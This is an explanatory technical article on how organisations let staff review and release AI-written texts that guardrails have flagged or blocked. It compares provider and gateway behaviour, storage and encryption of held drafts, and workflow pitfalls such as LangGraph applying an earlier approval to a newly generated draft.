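# Human approval of AI outputs that a guardrail has flagged or blocked

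## What happens when a guardrail stops an AI-written text?

Language models now write much of the text that organisations send straight to other people, such as answers on government websites and replies to customer emails. Training makes harmful output rare but does not eliminate it, and it cannot cover every organisation's own rules. Many organisations therefore add a guardrail, an automatic check on what goes into or comes out of a model that is separate from the model's training. When a text fails the check, the software may change it, stop it or hold it back. Each of these actions is called an intervention. Some interventions are mistakes, and an employee who reads the stopped text may find nothing wrong with it and want to send it. Whether they can depends on details of the software that few people examine before a harmless message is stopped.

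In a hypothetical case, a clinic uses a language model to draft replies to patients. A patient asks for the physiotherapy desk's phone number so she can move an appointment, and the model drafts a short, polite reply that includes it. The clinic has a privacy rule against phone numbers in outgoing messages, meant to keep one patient's details from reaching another. The rule flags the draft, even though the number is on the clinic's own website.

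### From prompt to recipient

Either the operator or the provider can stop that reply before it arrives. The operator is the organisation that runs the application built on the model, together with the staff who act for it. Here, the operator is the clinic. The provider is the company that serves the model, and it may run its own checks.

The operator's input check, if there is one, screens the patient's message first. Operators use input checks to block jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into output it should not give) and to stop personal data from spreading further than it should. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, has both kinds of check. Its software rejects any question in which it finds a phone number, email address or card number, and tells the user so, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, a record that the Department for Science, Innovation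 and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025 for a pilot of the service.

Next the message goes to the provider, whose filters may act on the prompt or on the model's response. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, describes adjustable filters for harms such as harassment and hate speech. These are off by default for recent models, but protections against a few core harms, such as child abuse, are always on. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that when a filter blocks the text, it empties the response's content field and the operator receives a code for the reason, so the clinic's staff would have no draft to review.

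If the draft is not blocked, it returns to the operator, and the output check screens it before it goes to the patient. The clinic's privacy rule applies at this point. Systems whose models can also take actions have more points to check. A tool call is a model's request to run a program or take an action, such as sending an email. Microsoft offers guardrails at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output.

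### The five verdicts

A guardrail can do more with a text than pass or block it. The software company Netresearch makes nr-llm, an open-source extension that gives all the AI features of a website built on the TYPO3 system one shared connection to language models. Netresearch's *ADR-085* (2026) sets out a design for nr-llm in which a guardrail returns one of five verdicts on each text.

| Verdict | What the software does | What the clinic's patient gets |
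|---|---|---|
| Allow | Passes the text on | The reply, with the number |
| Redact | Rewrites the text and runs the remaining guardrails on it, any of which may still deny it | The reply, with a gap where the number was |
| Retry | Asks the provider for a new response, once, and screens that | A second draft, if it passes |
| Require approval | Withholds the text and signals that a person should decide | Nothing until someone on the staff decides |
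| Deny | Withholds the text and reports a breach of policy | An error message, or nothing |

Only the require-approval verdict brings in a person. Redaction may well be the worst option for this patient, because the clinic's system would count the reply as sent and no one on the staff would have a reason to look at it. Redaction suits other material better. One of the two ready-made guardrails that Netresearch supplies masks strings that look like access keys, which hardly any reader needs. The other returns a denial whenever the provider's own filter has cut off a response, so that an empty or truncated text is not treated as an ordinary one.

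Netresearch caps the retry verdict at one attempt. Conductor, an open-source workflow engine, also documents a limit of one repair attempt, after which the workflow refuses to return anything. A cap is sensible because a new draft of the same reply is often blocked again. For checks on the prompt, Netresearch's *ADR-087* (2026) keeps the other four verdicts but ignores retry, because the model has not yet produced anything to replace.

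All of this assumes that the text is held until the guardrail has checked it. Many chat services instead stream their answers, showing the first words while the model is still producing the rest. Netresearch acknowledges in *ADR-086* (2026) that nr-llm's guardrails screen a streamed text only after all of it has been sent, when they can do no more than log a warning.

### Fixed rules, classifiers and judges

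The clinic's privacy rule is a fixed rule, meaning a pattern that a text either matches or doesn't. DSIT gives the example of a run of sixteen digits, which GOV.UK Chat treats as a card number. Fixed rules are cheap to run, fast and predictable, and they show exactly where in the text the match is. But a pattern for phone numbers checks only the form of a number, not whose it is or who asked for it, so it matches the physiotherapy desk's number and another patient's mobile alike. GOV.UK Chat's input check presumably has the same weakness. Going by DSIT's description, it would reject a question from someone who pastes in a number from a suspicious text message to ask whether it belongs to the tax office.

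A trained classifier is a model that has learned from examples to sort text into categories, usually with a score. The filters described in Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* rate content for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, each at four levels from safe to high, and by default they block anything rated medium or above.

A language-model judge is a further call to a language model, with written rules and the text to check. GOV.UK Chat uses one on its answers. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* documentation from April 2026, the judge returns "False" if an answer passes, or "True" and the numbers of the broken rules if it doesn't. A judge that receives the patient's question along with the draft could, in principle, take into account that she asked for the number. However, a judge requires an extra model call,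 adds some delay, and is harder to predict than a pattern. It also works less well for redaction. Umbraco, which makes software for managing websites, warns that its model-based checks cannot identify specific positions in a text, so a redact rule that relies on one only produces a warning.

Operators often combine the three. Flowable, which makes process-automation software, ranks its guardrails from simple limits on length and wording, which it calls the cheapest and fastest, to judges for questions that depend on context. Temporal, which makes software for running long workflows, suggests using fixed rules alongside a model's judgement and sending cases marked for review to a person.

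### False positives and the threshold

The clinic's draft is a false positive, a text that the guardrail flags although it breaks no rule. The draft matches the pattern, but the policy behind the pattern is about patients' details, and the draft contains none. A false negative is a text that breaks a rule and gets through.

Where a guardrail produces a score, the operator can set the threshold at which a text is flagged. A more lenient threshold blocks fewer harmless texts but lets more harmful ones through. Google offers settings it calls "block few", "block some" and "block most". In a worked example from Google Cloud, the developers instructed a Gemini model to be as mean as possible and asked it for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. With the filters at their strictest, the response came back empty because the classifier had rated it as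 harassment with a probability of 0.72, which is "medium". The same response would have passed at the most lenient threshold, and few operators would want it blocked.

Google's developer interface blocks text based only on how likely it is to be harmful, while Google Cloud's default method also considers how severe the harm would be. A threshold on probability alone can block a mild remark that is almost certainly rude and let through a more serious one that the classifier rates as less likely to be harmful.

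In an invented example, the clinic replaces its pattern with a classifier and sends 1,000 replies a week, 10 of which disclose another patient's details. At a strict threshold, the classifier might catch 9 of the 10 but also flag 5% of the 990 harmless replies, or about 50. Staff would then have 59 flagged texts to review, more than four in five of them harmless. At a looser threshold, it might flag only 1% of the harmless replies, or about 10, but catch 6 of the breaches and let 4 go out. Because breaches are rare, most of the texts staff review at either setting would be harmless ones flagged by mistake.

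### A message in place of the answer: GOV.UK Chat

Many operators have no one review the text that a guardrail stops. The Government Digital Service, which builds GOV.UK Chat, designed its output check in 2024, after red-team testers (people who attack a system on purpose to find its faults) exposed problems that the team did not believe it could solve by rewording its instructions to the model. Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) describes three options. A separate model call for each rule would be more transparent and flexible, but slower and more expensive. A single call for all the rules would be cheaper, but its prompt would be complex and might fail. The team also considered training a model for the purpose. With a live pilot approaching, it chose the single call, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also decided that a user whose answer failed the check would instead see a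 general message that did not name the rule.

The team knew that this would sometimes deprive people of good answers. It focused on the false-positive rate and was willing to accept some false negatives because the pilot was closed to the general public. A clinic that writes to real patients might well accept more false positives to reduce false negatives.

The service now runs on Anthropic's Claude models, and Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced its launch in the GOV.UK app in May 2026. A second model call still checks each answer for personal data and political rhetoric, among other things, and in DSIT's account of the 2025 pilot, the user receives the answer only once it has passed. Users can check the answers they receive against linked source pages, and staff review possible problems flagged by automated monitoring, as Government Digital Service's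 *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains. Neither of these human checks gives a user an answer that the guardrail withheld.

A live chat leaves little time for a person to review a blocked answer. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that answers took 10.7 seconds on average, which the team already thought slower than ideal. Streaming tested well with users, but it would mean redesigning some of the guardrails. A clinic has more time for review, since a patient who writes about an appointment can probably wait an hour.

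Outsiders can't easily tell how often GOV.UK Chat's check stops a good answer. In two pilots with about 26,000 questions, the guardrails stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts the team counted, which is good evidence about how often they miss one kind of attack. The service answers 88% of the questions within its scope, but the remaining 12% doesn't measure false positives, because those questions may have gone unanswered due to ambiguity or incomplete guidance.

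In other products, the message may not mention a guardrail. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian*, a set of guardrails for the company's workplace software, replaces a blocked result with a standard error message. Snyder explains on ServiceNow's site that support staff whose summary is blocked learn only that there was an error summarising the incident, and that they cannot override the block. Someone who mistakes a block for a malfunction is unlikely to ask for a review.

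### Approving an action and approving a text

Software advertised as having human approval may have no way for a person to approve a text that a guardrail has stopped, because the phrase usually refers to approving actions. *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI's current guide for developers, describes approvals as "the human-in-the-loop path for tool calls". In its example, a support system requests the cancellation of an order. The software records the request without carrying it out and saves the state of the run. A person approves or rejects the cancellation, perhaps much later, and the run continues from where it stopped. The same guide describes output guardrails as automatic checks that validate or redact the final text before it leaves the system.

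nr-llm makes much the same division. Netresearch's *ADR-084* (2026) specifies that when a model requests an action that needs consent, the software saves the conversation and the pending tool calls. After approval, it executes those calls and the model continues. For a finished text, the require-approval verdict produces a notice that names the guardrail and gives its reason. Netresearch's *ADR-086* (July 2026) left delivering the text after approval for future work.

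Approving an action is different from approving a text. Consent to cancel order 123 covers only the cancellation, and nobody has approved the closing message that the model then writes to the customer. In the clinic's case, the text already exists, and approving it should mean that the patient receives that text. A single approval can cover both the action and the text if the clinic's system uses a common design, in which it sends replies through an email tool and includes the draft in the tool call. Whoever approves the call can then see the whole text.

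### The reviewer's four choices

If the clinic's system supports approval of texts, the draft becomes a held output, a flagged text that the software stores unchanged until a reviewer decides what to do with it. Here the reviewer is the receptionist on duty, who can accept, correct, reject or regenerate the draft.

If the receptionist accepts the draft, the patient receives it unchanged. Her decision covers only this reply. Letting every future reply with that number skip the privacy rule would be an exemption, which is a larger step and perhaps not a receptionist's decision. If the model has given an old extension, she can correct the number and send the rest unchanged. Whether she accepts or corrects the draft, the software then releases it, which means delivering the held text without calling the model again. If she rejects the draft, the patient doesn't receive it, and someone should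 phone the patient instead.

Regeneration means calling the model again for the same task. This is reasonable when the draft is bad, for example because the model misunderstood the question. If the draft is good and the receptionist only wants to get it past the rule, regeneration is a poor choice, because it produces a new text that she has not read and that the guardrail will normally screen too. She can send the draft in front of her only if the system has kept it.

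## Does the blocked text still exist for someone to read?

Many systems keep no copy of a blocked draft. When the clinic's own guardrail blocks a draft, the clinic's software already has the text in memory because the guardrail had to read it, so the text is lost only if the programmers wrote no code to save it. When the provider's filter blocks the draft, the clinic gets only what the provider sends back, which may be a stock message, an error code or half a sentence. A filter can also stop the model partway through, in which case a complete draft never existed.

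### What providers send back

Amazon Bedrock is Amazon Web Services' (AWS) service for offering models from several companies. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three modes an operator can choose. In block mode, Bedrock replaces the text with a fixed message. In mask mode, which works only for sensitive information such as names and email addresses, it replaces each item with a tag like {EMAIL} and passes on the rest. In detect mode, it leaves the text unchanged and adds its findings to the trace, a diagnostic record that comes with the response.

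Barking Iguana's *Guardrails, Watermarks, and Refusals*, a post on a personal software blog, lists what the caller receives after a Bedrock block: a stop reason that software can easily recognise ("guardrail_intervened"), details of the policy that fired, and a refusal message that the operator can configure. The draft is not on that list, but it might be in the trace. AWS's *GuardrailTraceAssessment*, a page in the developers' reference, includes an optional field named modelOutput, described only as "The output from the model." AWS does not specify when Bedrock fills this field, so a clinic can't assume that it will contain the draft after a block. The trace is also optional, and AWS's *GuardrailConfiguration* shows that it can be enabled or disabled. A clinic could test this by turning the trace on, provoking a block with a harmless text and looking at the result, but a release step that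 relied on undocumented behaviour could stop working whenever AWS changed it.

A wrongly masked text is easier to repair. The trace keeps the original value of each masked item, as Barking Iguana notes, so the clinic's software could put the physiotherapy desk's number back where the tag is. Those stored values are also a reason not to copy whole traces into a log. The mask might also go unnoticed. AWS documents the "guardrail_intervened" code for blocks but not what a response contains when the guardrail has only masked something. Software that checks only for that code might send the patient a reply with a tag where the number should be.

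Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, attaches a finish reason to each response, a field that records why the text ended. The value is usually "stop", but it is "content_filter" when a filter has intervened. Netresearch, whose nr-llm extension connects to Azure and other providers, describes the text in these filtered responses as degraded or empty, so an operator receives a fragment at most.

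Microsoft can also label text without blocking it. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations*, the response can include, for each category of harm, the severity level and a true-or-false value for whether the filter removed the text. Where Microsoft allows operators to turn off blocking for a severity level, they can still get these labels. Some other checks, such as those for copyrighted text, have an annotate mode, which flags text but lets it through, and a filter mode, which flags and blocks it. One of these checks looks for statements that the supplied source material doesn't support. In annotate mode, it returns the start and end positions of the unsupported passage, which could help a reviewer find it faster.

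Gemini on Google Cloud, with its emptied content field, is the clearest case of a lost text.

Detect and annotate modes give an operator the most dependable copy, because the text arrives as an ordinary response with the finding beside it. The clinic's software can then read the finding, hold the draft and call the receptionist. But this makes the clinic, instead of the provider, solely responsible for stopping harmful text. AWS recommends detect mode for testing a guardrail before launch, when a mistake does little harm. In live use, a bug in the clinic's holding code would send every flagged draft to patients.

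### What frameworks and gateways send back

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building applications in which models call tools, runs output checks inside the operator's own program. OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that the check receives the finished output and returns a result. If the result marks the text as failed, the SDK throws an error, which halts the run and passes some information to the code that handles it. The guide does not list the blocked text among the error's contents, but the operator writes the check and can have it save the text. The SDK also allows the check to attach extra information to its result. In OpenAI's example, a second model judges whether a support answer contains mathematics, and the check attaches that model's reasoning. A clinic could attach the draft in the same way, or have the check save it to a database before returning the result.

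Other operators put their guardrails in a gateway, which is software through which an organisation routes all its calls to models. Databricks, a data-platform company, sells one. When a response fails an output guardrail in its gateway, the application receives an error that names the guardrail but contains none of the text. However, according to Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, operators can switch on an "inference table", a log with one row for each request that reached the model, and the row for a blocked response contains the model's raw output. If the operator also logs the guardrail's own calls, a shared request number links the draft to the guardrail's verdict. So the clinic's technical staff could recover the draft, but the receptionist couldn't unless someone built her a screen that reads from the table.

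The AISIX gateway, from the software company API7, withholds the whole body of a blocked response and returns an error. It also has a monitor mode that, according to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, delivers the text unchanged and records what the guardrail would have done. This mode is much less useful for approval than Bedrock's detect mode, because AISIX writes its finding to the operator's usage records and gives the application no signal to hold the draft. Someone who reads the records the next morning sees the finding after the patient has received the message.

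A log-only mode can also change what happens when the check fails. A Databricks guardrail that fails or times out normally blocks the text, but in log mode it silently lets the text through. An operator that builds its own hold on top of such a mode needs to hold any text that has no verdict.

Some gateways deliver the block message in place of the answer without marking it as an error. Redpanda, a data-infrastructure company, explains that when a guardrail intervenes, its gateway returns an error to an AI agent that identifies itself, but sends a person in a chat client or an operator's own application code the block message as though the model had written it. An application that sends replies automatically could then forward a stock refusal to the patient and mark her question as answered.

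| System and mode | What the application receives | Can the operator recover the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, block | A fixed message and a stop reason | Uncertain. The trace has a field for the model's output, but AWS does not state when Bedrock fills it |
| Amazon Bedrock, mask | The text with tags in place of sensitive items | Yes, if the trace is on |
| Amazon Bedrock, detect | The full text, with findings in the trace | Yes |
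| Azure OpenAI, filter | An empty or partial text marked "content_filter" | No, or only a fragment |
| Azure OpenAI, annotate | The full text with labels | Yes |
| Gemini on Google Cloud, block | An empty content field and a reason code | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | An error | Yes, if the operator's check saves the text |
| Databricks gateway, enforce | An error naming the guardrail | Yes, if the inference table is on |
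| AISIX gateway, block | An error | Not from the response |
| nr-llm, require approval | A notice with the guardrail's name and reason | No, at least up to version 0.34 |

### nr-llm: an approval verdict with nothing to approve

nr-llm is the one system in the table whose guardrails can ask for a person's approval of a text, and it is also one of those that keep no text to approve. The notice that comes with its require-approval verdict is an exception, another word for the kind of error described above. At first, nr-llm's playground, a page where administrators test the system, didn't recognise this signal. It displayed a server error and recorded the run as a crash. Netresearch corrected the display on 18 July 2026, so that the page reports a text flagged for approval. But the exception still had no copy of the text and no saved state from which the run could continue.

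Two days later, Netresearch's *ADR-092* (2026) introduced a record of why each agent run ended. A run is one task in which a model may call tools several times. A run that stops because a guardrail requires approval is now marked as failed, with the reason "approval_denied". The label is misleading because the run ends before any reviewer could have seen the text, so nobody has denied anything. An operator who used these records to measure how often staff reject flagged texts would be counting texts that no one had read.

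Netresearch's software already has most of what it would need to hold flagged text for approval, because it can save a run that is waiting for consent to a tool call and resume it later. According to ADR-092, for finished texts the guardrail would also have to return the flagged content and the conversation, as the tool path does. Netresearch deferred this to a separate change with its own design record.

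However, according to *Agent runs* in TYPO3's administration manual, a run pauses for approval when the model calls a tool that requires it, "or when a guardrail demands it". An administrator who read this would expect the clinic's flagged draft to appear in the approvals inbox.

An approver almost certainly wouldn't see the blocked text. The approver's card, as the same manual page describes it, lists the names of the pending tools and the exact arguments the model proposed, and has no place for a finished answer. Netresearch's *ADR-109* (2026), the design for the inbox, covers runs that are waiting for consent to a tool call or for a person to fill in a form. The code also treats waiting for consent and being stopped by a guardrail as different outcomes. In Netresearch's *ADR-101* (2026), "awaiting approval" means that the software has saved a run and can resume it, while "guardrail approval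 required" is a result that the software has already closed. The manual's clause about guardrails is probably a mistake or a description of something Netresearch meant to build. Oddly, ADR-101 removed a very similar false status elsewhere. Older code reported that a run was awaiting approval of a tool call even when the database had failed to save it, so any attempt to approve it was bound to fail.

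The later version 0.34 did not add the release step, as far as its design records show. TYPO3's *Architecture Decision Records* lists the titles up to number 186, and none concerns the release of a flagged answer. The project also requires anyone who overturns part of a decision to mark its record, and Netresearch had not marked the record of the original guardrail design this way. There is less evidence about versions after 0.34. The description that Netresearch publishes with version 0.55.2, which was current on 2 December 2026, mentions human approval for tools that change a website, but not for flagged answers. An operator on a recent version can check by writing a guardrail that requires approval for a harmless word, triggering it and looking in the inbox.

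Until Netresearch builds the step, a developer could probably supply part of it. nr-llm activates any guardrail that a developer adds to its code and passes it each response it has to check, so a custom guardrail could save the draft before returning its verdict. The clinic would still need a screen for the receptionist and a way to send what she approves.

### Text that has already reached the reader

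If the application streams its output, the patient may see some or all of the text before a guardrail has finished checking it. The application can then delete the text from the screen, but she may already have copied it or acted on it.

The safe course is to hold everything until the checks finish. *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, recommends this where compliance is critical, but notes that the user then watches a spinner until both the generation and the check are done. Suppose a model produces 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, a reply has 300 tokens, and the guardrail takes one second. The first word appears after seven seconds with a full hold, whereas with streaming it can appear almost at once. The software can still display the text bit by bit after the check, but that only makes the wait longer.

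Various products try for something in between. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA, can check a stream in chunks. In a sample configuration from NVIDIA, the software sends words to the user immediately and runs a check once 200 tokens have accumulated. At 50 tokens a second, the user would have four seconds' worth of text on screen before the first check began. Checking in chunks limits how much of a bad answer reaches the user, but with this setup some of it can always appear before a check.

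nr-llm uses a narrower method that really does prevent a leak, though only of things that it can mask. The difficulty is that a secret can arrive in two pieces. An access key might begin at the end of one chunk and finish in the next, and neither half would match the pattern for a key. Netresearch's *ADR-088* (2026) solves this by always keeping back the last 128 bytes, roughly twenty words of English. Each time a new chunk arrives, the software applies the mask to the raw text again and sends only what lies before those 128 bytes. By the time any part of a key would be due to go out, enough of the key has arrived for the pattern to match. The reader hardly notices the delay. An earlier version of the method gave up after 50 kilobytes and passed the rest through unmasked, which leaked any secret beyond that point, and Netresearch replaced it with a moving window within a day.

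Masking doesn't help when a person must approve the text, because a mask can act on a few characters at a time but a reviewer has to judge the whole message. Netresearch accepts in the same record that a hard block "needs the non-streaming path". When a guardrail in API7's AISIX gateway checks a reply in windows and blocks one, the gateway discards the text it is holding and ends the stream with an error. The patient may then have the opening of a reply, while the staff have no complete draft to approve. Redpanda's gateway can't return an error for a block partway through, even to an AI agent, because the response has already begun, so the block message arrives in the middle of the answer.

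Databricks avoids all this by refusing to stream from any endpoint that has an output guardrail. The rule is blunt, but it is a sound default for any text that might need approval. It also has no downside when nobody is watching the text appear, as with the clinic's emails. Streaming matters only if the recipient sees it. The clinic's server can accept a streamed response from the provider, collect all of it and hold it like any other draft. It may have to accept a stream, since Microsoft offers its check for unsupported statements only on streamed responses.

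AISIX can also hold a whole stream, up to a size limit. For many of its guardrails the default limit is 262,144 bytes, enough for many short book chapters, and the gateway blocks anything longer. An operator can set it to release longer texts instead, but then AISIX sends out text it hasn't fully inspected.

### The cost of keeping flagged text

A store of held outputs gathers the texts most likely to contain something that should not get out. In the invented week at the clinic with the strict classifier, nine of the 59 flagged drafts disclosed another patient's details. At that rate, if the clinic kept every flagged draft for a year, it would have about 470 such disclosures in one place. Anyone who broke into its database could read the details that the privacy rule had kept from the patients.

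Software can create such a store by accident. nr-llm passes each response from the provider through a series of layers before it reaches the application. In the first design, the guardrail was the outermost layer, so it acted last. A layer inside it cached the original response for 24 hours to answer repeated requests without calling the model again. If a model repeated an access key, the user saw a masked version, but the key itself stayed in the cache, which several systems might share. Netresearch found the fault and, on 19 July 2026, moved the guardrail inside both layers that store responses, so that it masks or blocks text before either layer can save it.

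The repair was right, but it also affects approval. Under the first design, a text that needed approval could stay in the cache for a day, though no reviewer would have found it there. Under the second, no copy reaches the cache. An operator that wants to release flagged texts therefore has to keep them in storage built for that purpose, with protections that an ordinary cache lacks.

Encryption is the obvious protection, and nr-llm shows why it is needed. When a run pauses for consent to a tool call, the software must save the conversation word for word to resume it exactly, so it can't remove private details first. Until July 2026 it saved these conversations as plain text. Netresearch's *ADR-114* (2026) acknowledges that anyone with access to the database, a backup or a copy made for technical support could read them. Netresearch then encrypted each saved run with a separate key and encrypted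 those keys with a master key. If the master key is unavailable, the software doesn't save the run, which is safer than saving it unencrypted.

The first version of this encryption had a flaw that would have made every waiting run permanently unreadable, with no error message, the first time an organisation replaced its master key. Organisations do this from time to time, and each replacement has to lock all the individual keys again under the new master. Netresearch's key-management software did so only for keys in its own table, while the keys for waiting runs were in another. Netresearch had already shipped the flaw in version 0.24.0 and had written in its design record that the case was covered. In a clinic, the same fault would make every draft awaiting a decision unreadable at once. A team can check for it by replacing the key on a test system, with a few drafts waiting, before relying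 on any such store.

Encryption also has to suit how the operator arranges its data. LangChain's Agent Server, which runs AI agents, has built-in encryption that uses one key for the whole installation, and LangChain recommends it in most cases. An operator that serves several customers and wants a separate key for each must write its own encryption. A company holding drafts for twenty clinics would have good reason to do this, because a stolen key would then expose only one clinic's drafts.

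Encryption doesn't protect the text from people who are allowed to open the store, so the operator has to limit who has access. In nr-llm, ordinary users see only the runs they started, while administrators and people with an approval permission see every run. A person with that permission can decide on a colleague's waiting run but can't open its full history, and the history page shows everyone only sizes, names and timings, not the text. The approver still has to read the pending request to judge it. Netresearch displays that request as plain characters, not web code, because an outsider may have influenced what the model wrote, and a browser could otherwise run instructions hidden in it. A screen that shows held drafts needs the same precaution.

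Copies outside the main store are easy to forget. A Databricks operator who logs both the model's calls and the guardrail's calls has the blocked text in two tables, and deleting it from one leaves it in the other. API7 warns that usage records from older versions of AISIX may contain values taken from requests, including secrets, and that upgrading the gateway does not clean the old records.

Finally, each held text needs a deletion date. If that date is too early, drafts disappear before anyone reviews them. nr-llm therefore has two settings, one for finished runs and a longer one for runs that are still waiting, and it clears the saved conversation as soon as a run ends. But TYPO3 warns that nothing gets deleted until someone runs the purge, so an operator who never schedules it keeps every undecided run indefinitely. Snyder explains that ServiceNow's guardrail monitoring uses a log that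 keeps data for 30 days. A draft about moving an appointment is useless once the appointment has passed, so the clinic might delete undecided drafts after a week and keep only a note of who decided what, and when.

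## Why does generating the text again often fail?

When the receptionist approves the draft with the physiotherapy desk's number, she expects the patient to receive that draft. The clinic's software may instead run the whole task again, put the stored draft back through the rule that stopped it, or switch the rule off for a while. The patient may then get nothing, or a reply that no one at the clinic has read.

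### Starting again under the same rule

A developer can easily treat approval as permission to generate the reply again. After the receptionist approves, the software resubmits the patient's question to the model. The new reply also includes the number, because the patient asked for it, so the privacy rule flags it. The rule checks only the text, and nothing links the new reply to her approval of a very similar one a minute earlier. The receptionist therefore gets a second approval request, and if she approves it, she will get a third.

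LangGraph, LangChain's framework for AI workflows, shows how this can happen. A developer divides the work into steps called nodes, and a node can pause to ask a person something. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, the software saves the workflow's state at the pause and waits indefinitely for an answer. Each saved state belongs to a thread with its own ID, and the application must send the same ID with the answer. A different ID starts "a brand-new thread with an empty state".

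Suppose the clinic's developer writes a single node that calls the model for a draft, runs the privacy rule on it, and pauses for the receptionist if the rule flags it. She approves the draft, but the approve button submits the task under a new thread ID. LangChain's documentation implies, though no test has confirmed, that the new thread would not contain her approval. The node would then write another draft, the rule would flag it, and the node would pause again.

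Keeping the thread doesn't help if the workflow returns to the start of the node after each approval. LangGraph keeps a separate list of answers for each task that executes a node, so a new pass through the node presumably starts with an empty list. If the rule denies flagged texts outright instead of pausing, the receptionist won't see a second request after approving the reply, and the patient will get an error message.

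### An old approval on new words

A worse fault occurs when the application resumes the paused node correctly, with the same thread ID. LangGraph "restarts the entire node from the beginning" instead of continuing from the line where it paused, so everything before the pause runs again, including the call to the model. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a developer asks whether this is a sign of bad design. The reply is that it is "the contract", and that developers should assume it will happen every time.

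When the restarted node reaches the pause again, LangGraph doesn't stop. It returns the answer that the person has already given. It finds that answer by position, so the first answer goes to the first pause that the node reaches, and the second answer to the second pause. It doesn't compare the text that the person saw with the text now in memory. For the clinic's node, the documentation implies this sequence:

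1. The model writes draft A, which contains the desk's number.
2. The rule flags draft A, and the node pauses and shows it to the receptionist.
3. She reads draft A and approves it.
4. The node starts again from the top, and the model writes draft B.
5. The rule flags draft B, which also contains a number.
6. The node reaches its pause, and LangGraph supplies the receptionist's "yes".
7. The clinic sends draft B.

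Draft B will usually be much like draft A, so a team could run such a system for months without noticing the problem. But suppose the model includes another patient's mobile number in draft B. The privacy rule correctly flags the draft, and the stored approval then lets it through. The log would show a flagged text, an approval and a delivery, in the right order. If draft B contains no number, the rule passes it, the node never reaches the pause, and the patient again gets a reply that the receptionist hasn't seen.

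Matching by position causes more trouble when a node has several checks. Say the clinic adds a second rule that pauses for any reply mentioning a dose of medicine. The first draft contains only a phone number, and the receptionist approves it. The second draft leaves out the number but tells the patient to take two tablets. The restarted node now reaches the medicine pause first and applies the "yes" that she gave for the phone number. For this reason, LangChain warns developers not to skip pauses conditionally within a node. But a pause for flagged text has to be conditional, because the node should pause only when a rule fires.

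LangChain also warns against loops, but a developer might well use one to let the receptionist reject drafts until she likes one of them. Suppose she rejects draft A. The node restarts, writes draft B and applies her "no" to it without showing it to her, then writes draft C and pauses. She approves draft C. The node restarts again, applies the "no" to a new draft D and the "yes" to a new draft E, and the patient receives draft E, which she has never read.

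If the node adds each draft to the approvals inbox before it pauses, the receptionist would approve one draft and then find another there, with slightly different wording and no explanation. LangChain notes that code before a pause runs again each time execution resumes, so it can create duplicate records.

In *LangGraph HITL*, a post on DEV Community, the developer anton demonstrates the fault with a small betting program. The program draws random scores for two footballers, recommends the one with the higher score, and pauses for the user's consent. Messi leads by 4 to 2, and the user approves a bet on him. The node then restarts, draws new scores of 1 for Messi and 5 for Ronaldo, and returns Ronaldo as the confirmed bet. The random scores stand in for live data, but a model call before the pause would cause the same problem, since a model seldom writes the same text twice.

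anton first tried to fix this with a LangGraph feature that saves the result of a single operation, so that the operation doesn't run again. It worked on anton's own computer. On LangChain's server it failed without any error message, and anton took three days to find out why. The server supplies its own storage when the program runs, while the feature looked for storage that the developer had set up beforehand. Whether or not LangChain has since changed this, an operator should run the test that anton suggests on the live system as well as on a laptop. The test is to write a line to the log just before the pause, approve something, and see whether the line appears twice.

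Some frameworks, such as OpenAI's Agents SDK, avoid this restart by resuming the same run from its saved state after a person approves a tool call. In LangGraph, a developer can avoid the fault by putting the model call in an earlier node and having the paused node read the saved result.

### The approved text meets the same check

Suppose the clinic keeps draft A and, after the receptionist approves it, passes that exact text to the code that sends replies. If the privacy rule also runs there, it blocks the draft again. A fixed rule always returns the same result for the same text, so approving the draft again has no effect.

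This can happen without anyone intending a second check. The clinic may screen texts once in the application that drafts them and again in a gateway that handles all outgoing mail. A developer who adds an approval step to the application may not know about the rule in the gateway.

Pydantic, which makes tools for the Python programming language, describes a deliberate second check on tool calls in *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*. In its guardrail software, a check can allow a tool call, block it or hold it for a person to decide, among other things. After the person approves the call, the software resumes the run and repeats the check. If the result is again to hold the call, the software ignores it because a person has already decided. A block still takes effect, and Pydantic notes that a changed policy can therefore stop a call that someone has approved.

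This makes sense because a clinic that tightened its rules overnight might not want yesterday's approvals to override today's rules. But the method needs separate verdicts for "a person should decide" and "this must not happen". The clinic's privacy rule may have only a block verdict, which leaves the software no verdict to disregard after a person approves. Pydantic's design doesn't resolve this for finished texts, because its check on the final output has no approval verdict.

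Resuming the run also repeats the check on the user's prompt. When there is no new prompt, the software checks the latest one in the history, and if the check blocks it, a refusal message replaces the model's response. If the check is a fixed rule, this matters only if someone has changed the rule in the meantime. If the check is a language model, the patient's question could pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday, after the receptionist has approved the action it led to.

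Screening a text again makes more sense if the reviewer has edited it. A draft accepted without edits has already been screened, and the receptionist approved it despite the result.

### Switching the rule off

Approval can also apply to the rule instead of the text. Akto's *Manage Human Approval Requests* describes a beta feature of the company's security software for AI systems. When an attempt triggers a policy with this setting, the software blocks the attempt and sends a request to the designated approvers. If an approver accepts, Akto stops enforcing that policy against the actor, which may be a user, a computer or a network address. The approver chooses whether this lasts "Always" or for a number of days, after which enforcement resumes.

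Akto says that approval lets future attempts through, but doesn't mention delivering the blocked one, so approval is an exemption rather than a release. In the clinic's case, draft A would stay blocked, and someone would have to ask the model for a new reply. That reply would go to the patient without being checked against the privacy rule, and the receptionist would have read only draft A.

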